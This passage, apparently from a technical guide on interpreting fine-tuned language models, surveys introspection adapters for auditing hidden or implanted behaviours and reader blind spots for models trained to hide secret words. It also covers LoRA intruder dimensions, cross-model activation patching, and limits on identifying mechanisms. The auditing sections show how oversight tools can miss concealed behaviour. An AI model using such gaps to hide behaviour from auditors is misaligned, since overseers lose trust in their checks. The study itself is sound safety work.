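In nearly all these tests, the researchers had deliberately implanted the behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for unintended changes instead. They tested 213 tuned models from Hugging Face, and their base models, on 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories. A judge model scored harmful compliance from 1 to 5. For each category, the correct answer was the difference between the tuned model's average score and its base model's. Reporting adapters then learned to say whether a model had become safer or riskier, and to describe the change.

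An ordinary reporting adapter receives only the vector x that enters each matrix. The researchers' Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter receives the base matrix's output W₀x and the tuned adapter's output ΔWx separately, which isolates what tuning added. It generally did better than the ordinary adapter, and both worked to some extent on unseen models and safety categories.

A correct verdict here is weaker evidence than naming a strange habit. If 80 per cent of tuned models had become riskier in some category, always answering "riskier" would be right 80 per cent of the time. The reporting adapter has to beat that guess before its verdict is evidence about a particular model. Yoshida and colleagues also swapped activations between runs and found that the verdict depended mainly on the outputs of the base model's own weights in late feed-forward blocks. The verdict could still reflect the tuning,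 because those blocks were processing a residual stream that the adapters had already changed.

### Invented reports

Reporting adapters often describe behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues warn that introspection adapters tend to report behaviours from their own training data when they detect nothing else, especially on the base model.

Kutsyk and Zieliński measured this on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked 100 general questions five times each and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right. The introspection adapter had a hit rate of 100 per cent for a model that inserts French phrases into English answers, and zero for a model that switches to French entirely. At least 99 per cent of the answers it gave about the second model described a behaviour that model did not have. For the model that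 inserts phrases, changing only the LoRA settings used to tune it cut the hit rate from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero.

Across all eight models, 59 per cent of the introspection adapter's answers were inventions, compared with 29 per cent of SAR's. Their average hit rates were 39 and 66 per cent respectively. The hit rate can be high even when many reports are false. If each answer had an independent 20 per cent chance of being right, the hit rate over five answers would be 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent, but four out of five answers would be wrong. An auditor who doesn't know the truth therefore has to treat each report as a hypothesis and test it on new prompts, as with descriptions drawn from answers alone.

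### Blind spots

A reader can also learn not to report something. The activation readers that Bersia and Gaintseva trained, described earlier, became worse at naming a secret word if they had learned from a model that was hiding it. The effect was large for models that gave hints without naming their word:

| Reader trained on | Secret word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The base model, which had no secret | 94% |
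| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Even when the reader didn't name the secret word, a simple classifier could still identify it from the reader's activations far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon", the reader with a blind spot for "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability, and the other reader did the reverse.

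Introspection adapters may have a similar weakness. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviours, first adding them after the introspection adapter was trained, and then having them in the base model throughout its training. Correct reports fell from 22 and 26 per cent in the first case to 8 and 10 per cent in the second. If the clinic's base model already had an odd habit when the reader was trained, the reader's failure to report it would be poor evidence that the habit was absent.

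## Do models that behave alike work alike inside?

Two models can give the same answers and compute them differently, so a change in the answers is weak evidence about the change inside. Suppose the clinic reasons like this:

1. On the prompts we tried, the adapted model recommends a doctor more often than the base model.
2. So it does this on medical questions in general.
3. An adapter that detects medical topics would have this effect.
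4. So our adapter works by detecting medical topics.

More testing can support the claim about medical questions in general, but not the conclusion about topic detection, because a constant push towards "doctor", like the one described earlier, could produce the same answers as topic detection on every prompt.

### Two weights, one output

A model with only two weights already has this problem. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and multiplies the result by w₂:

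y = w₂ × w₁ × x.

With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6x. Doubling w₁ gives 12x for every input, and so does doubling w₂, so nobody can tell from the outputs which layer changed. Looking at or setting the value between the two layers settles it:

| Model | Middle value for x = 1 | Output for x = 1 | Output if someone sets the middle value to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| w₁ doubled | 4 | 12 | 30 |
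| w₂ doubled | 2 | 12 | 60 |

Someone with the adapter file could also read off which weight changed. But in a real model, an adapter changes many matrices at once, and a list of the changed numbers doesn't explain how they produce a recommendation.

Similar token probabilities also don't guarantee similar internal representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves this for the class of models it covers, even when the KL divergence between two models is small. It also defines another distance between output distributions for which closeness does imply similar representations, up to certain invertible linear transformations. Comparing outputs can therefore give some information about whether two models are similar inside, but only with a suitable distance and under assumptions about the kind of model.

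### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA and full fine-tuning often reach the same score on a task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained 15 classifiers of each kind to recognise unsafe prompts. LoRA averaged 84.45 per cent accuracy and full fine-tuning 84.07 per cent. These figures measure only accuracy, so two classifiers with these scores would still disagree on about 31 per cent of the prompts if they made their mistakes on different ones.

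Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the weights of models tuned with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. They tuned RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, on six tasks where both methods reached equivalent accuracy, and also examined versions of LLaMA2-7B tuned on code or mathematics. They applied singular value decomposition to each whole weight matrix before and after tuning, and looked at the ten strongest output directions of the tuned matrix. They called a direction an intruder dimension if it had a low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix. The LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and the fully fine-tuned models had almost none. Intruder dimensions also disappeared from LoRA models at very high rank, and a mathematics model tuned with a rank-2,048 adapter had none.

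An intruder dimension can be a combination of directions that the base model already used. For example, an equal mix of 4,096 original singular vectors has a cosine of only 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016 with each of them. *VeFA* (2025) therefore proposes a definition that compares whole subspaces instead of single vectors.

The difference probably arises because LoRA concentrates its update in a few directions. Suppose an update has a total squared size of 100, and a new direction must have a strength of at least 5 to stand out in the matrix. The update produces an intruder if it lies in a single direction, where its strength is 10, but not if it is spread evenly over 100 directions, with a strength of 1 in each. In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate such a threshold for each layer from the original weights. Their prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in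 82 per cent of cases. Updates from full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether the intruders do anything. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with strength σ and directions u and v, and rescaled it:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Multiplying an intruder's strength by λ leaves it unchanged at λ = 1 and removes it at λ = 0. Forgetting here means the rise in the model's prediction error on text like its pretraining data. For a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 lowered accuracy by 0.1 per cent and forgetting by 33.3 per cent. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that the intruders cause part of the forgetting in LoRA models, and that performance on the task hardly depends on their full size.

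The models matched on the training task, but unlike in the two-weight example, their internal difference showed up in their outputs outside it. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it forgot more. It also did worse when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter before starting the next, because each task added its own intruders.

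This result suggests that findings about LoRA may not apply to full fine-tuning. Fully fine-tuned models usually forget more although they have almost no intruders, so their forgetting must have another cause. The two methods can also change different parts of the model. In the reinforcement-learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did. It also left the token embeddings and the final output matrix unchanged, while full fine-tuning altered both.

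Even LoRA adapters differ a lot from one another. Xie and Alanwar found no intruders in any layer of OLMo-2 at rank 256, but found them in 91 per cent of Mistral's layers. Doubling the strength of that Mistral adapter raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.7 to 9,092. Anyone who rescales an adapter to study a behaviour should therefore check that the model still works.

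Findings about a few strong directions in the weights seem the least likely to carry over between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Findings about activations are more likely to carry over, and the readable traces in activation differences appeared with both methods. But the misalignment from insecure code appeared with LoRA and not with full fine-tuning, so it is safer to repeat an experiment with the other method than to assume the result will hold.

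### Thin wrappers over old abilities

Researchers have argued since at least 2023 about whether tuning builds new mechanisms or reuses old ones. Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied this in small transformers whose abilities they controlled (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). They tuned the models by continuing ordinary training at a tenth or a hundredth of the original learning rate, rather than with LoRA.

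In one experiment, researchers trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, then tuned it to count *b* on strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*. The tuned model seems to have counted *a* and added 1, because it failed on strings without that pattern. It also stopped giving correct counts of *a*. But when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons from a model tuned at a low learning rate, it counted *a* well again and got worse at the new task. They call such a small change from tuning a "wrapper" around an ability that is still there.

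They found something similar in models trained on simple stories and then tuned not to write plot twists. One of these wrote twists in 12 per cent of its stories, the same as a control model that had never seen any in training. The researchers then trained both to write twists:

| Training steps | Tuned not to write twists | Never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
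| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but one still had something that made twists easier to learn. Its faster relearning doesn't show what that was. The deleted neurons are stronger evidence, although they come from a much simpler model.

### Patching activations between models

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about a real language model, Llama-7B, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Each prompt gave the locations of seven objects ("The apple is in Box F"), and the model had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

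They identified a circuit, a set of components that together perform the task, consisting of 72 attention heads. (An attention block contains several heads, each of which moves information between positions separately.) Some heads work out the position of the right object in the text, others pass this position on, and a last group uses it to fetch the object's name. To test the circuit alone, the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. They then tested the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of the model:

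| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues conclude that tuning improved the existing mechanism, because the old circuit reaches 88 or 89 per cent of the arithmetic models' accuracy. But a circuit that had not improved at all would still reach 80 per cent, since accuracy was 66 before tuning and 82 after. The old heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. When the researchers searched for the arithmetic models' own circuits, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the old ones. The added heads seemed to do the same jobs as the old ones, which suggests that these models use the old method with many more heads.

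To find out which heads carried the improvement, they invented cross-model activation patching:

1. Run the tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads at the chosen positions.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt.
3. When the base model reaches those heads, replace their outputs with the saved ones.
4. Let the base model finish with its own weights, and record its answer.
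5. Repeat this for many prompts, and compare the accuracy with that of both unpatched models.

Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two prompts. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the experimenter saves an activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Patching between models keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model, so it tests what tuning changed.

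A natural way to express the result is

share transferred = (patched − base) / (tuned − base).

For both arithmetic models, patching the heads that fetch the object's name transferred the whole improvement. Patching the heads that pass on the position transferred a substantial part. The experiment also showed that the base model could use activations from a tuned model, which was not guaranteed.

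However, a component's output can change just because its input did, as in the earlier example of a layer the adapter never touched. The name-fetching heads come last, so their outputs may contain improvements made earlier in the circuit. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore distinguishes copying activations from copying weights. With a LoRA adapter, copying one layer's weights means switching on only that layer's update.

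### When the base model starts out poor

Later studies suggest that the answer depends on what the base model could already do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) supports the view that tuning reuses existing components. On a task where the model has to work out who received something, tuning strengthened the old components and added others that copied them. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) objects that such studies choose tasks the base model already does fairly well. On five mathematics tasks where tuning made a large difference, it found that new circuits emerged and that the connections between components changed more than the components did.

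The kind of training also matters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The reasoning models were complete models released by their developers, not LoRA adapters. For each pair, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector in the base model for each category. The base model then wrote the answer. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

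This hybrid closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11 per cent when it was trained on another model's written-out reasoning. The two kinds of reasoning model did about equally well on benchmarks at similar sizes. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, and that copying another model's reasoning installs new ones.

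The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The hybrid needs the reasoning model to choose the vectors, so the 76 per cent doesn't come from the base model alone. A low score might also mean that one vector per category is a poor way to reproduce a mechanism the base model does have. Recovery rose to 15 or 20 per cent in the larger copied models, which is consistent with either explanation.

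### Sufficient, necessary and actually used

Copying a component's activity from the adapted model into the base model tests whether that activity is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it from the adapted model tests whether it is necessary. Neither test settles whether the adapted model normally uses the component to produce the behaviour.

A component can be sufficient for a behaviour but unnecessary if another component can also produce it, as with the two layers that each raised the "doctor" logit by more than enough. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised model, any number of components can be redundant in this way.

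Patching can also produce a behaviour through a route that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. Here is a version with numbers. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit).

The output doesn't depend on the first unit, and the second unit is always zero, so the network really uses only the third. Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction in which the first two units rise together:

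| | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run, x = 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Normal run, x = 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along the shared direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Patch the first two units completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The patch along one direction gives exactly the output of the other run, but it does so by activating a unit that is inactive in every normal run. The matching output can therefore mislead us into thinking that the network stores x along that direction. We can detect this mistake by copying the first two units in full, which has no effect.

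The same check works in language models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case where patching one direction in a feed-forward block reduced a logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole block increased it by 8 per cent. A much larger effect from part of a block than from the whole suggests a dormant route.

Similar caution applies to directions that summarise the difference between two models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied activations from a tuned model into its base model. Copying only the coordinates that describe a periodic (Fourier) pattern raised accuracy from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, so that pattern accounted for almost none of the improvement. Copying the main directions of difference raised it to 73.0 per cent, so a few directions were enough to produce that gain. But the researchers chose these directions because they contained most of the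 difference, so the result doesn't show what the directions represent.

### More than one explanation can fit

Even a perfect set of experiments may be consistent with several mechanisms. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense.

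Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The network was small enough that the researchers could test every circuit in it, and 85 different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these had about 536 interpretations as logic gates that were consistent with its activations.

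They also worked in the other direction. They started with two candidate algorithms and, for each, looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Larger networks had more explanations, and networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Nobody can count all the explanations of a large language model in this way, so it is unknown how bad the problem is there.

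Part of the trouble is too much freedom in matching an algorithm to a network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can match any network perfectly if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched almost perfectly. So researchers have to restrict the translation, for example to linear functions, and the result depends on whether that restriction is right.

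The result also depends on more ordinary choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and reports that the evidence about circuits did not hold up across them. There may also be no single mechanism to find. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that variants of one task could give circuits with little overlap. The clinic's adapter might use one mechanism to recommend a doctor for chest pain and another to recommend one for a child's fever.

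A common reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues recount that defenders of subspace patching answered the objection about dormant routes by pointing out that their explanations can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results.

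This reply is right as long as the rival explanations predict the same result for the intervention someone wants to make. In the two-weight example, halving the final output restores the base model whether w₁ or w₂ doubled, so anyone who only wants to do that can ignore the question. But setting the middle value to 10 should give 30 if w₁ doubled and 60 if w₂ doubled. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that when two readings both fit the existing data, only differing predictions can decide between them. The clinic could add the adapter's average push to the base model and ask it a non-medical question, such as one about a contract. If the adapter works by a constant push, adding the average push should affect the answer much as the adapter does. If the adapter detects medical topics, the average push should affect the answer in a way that the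 adapter doesn't.

### How much evidence each claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they require. Observing that an activation goes along with refusals supports only a correlation. Changing the activation and seeing refusals change supports a causal effect on the tested prompts, but not the claim that this is the model's refusal mechanism. Applied to an adapter, the least evidence for each claim is roughly this:

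| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A difference exists | Both models' outputs on the same prompts differ by more than repeated runs of one model do | 65 refusals instead of 40, with paired prompts and a test for chance |
| The adapter caused it | The difference appears when the adapter is on and disappears when it is off, with everything else fixed | The same checkpoint, template and settings in both runs |
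| A component mediates it | Swapping the component's whole output between the two models moves the behaviour, and swapping others that changed by a similar amount moves it less | Restoring the base model's output in one layer removes most of the new refusals |
| A mechanism explains it | A step-by-step account correctly predicts new interventions and new prompts on which its rivals predict something else | The account predicts what the average push does to a question about a contract |
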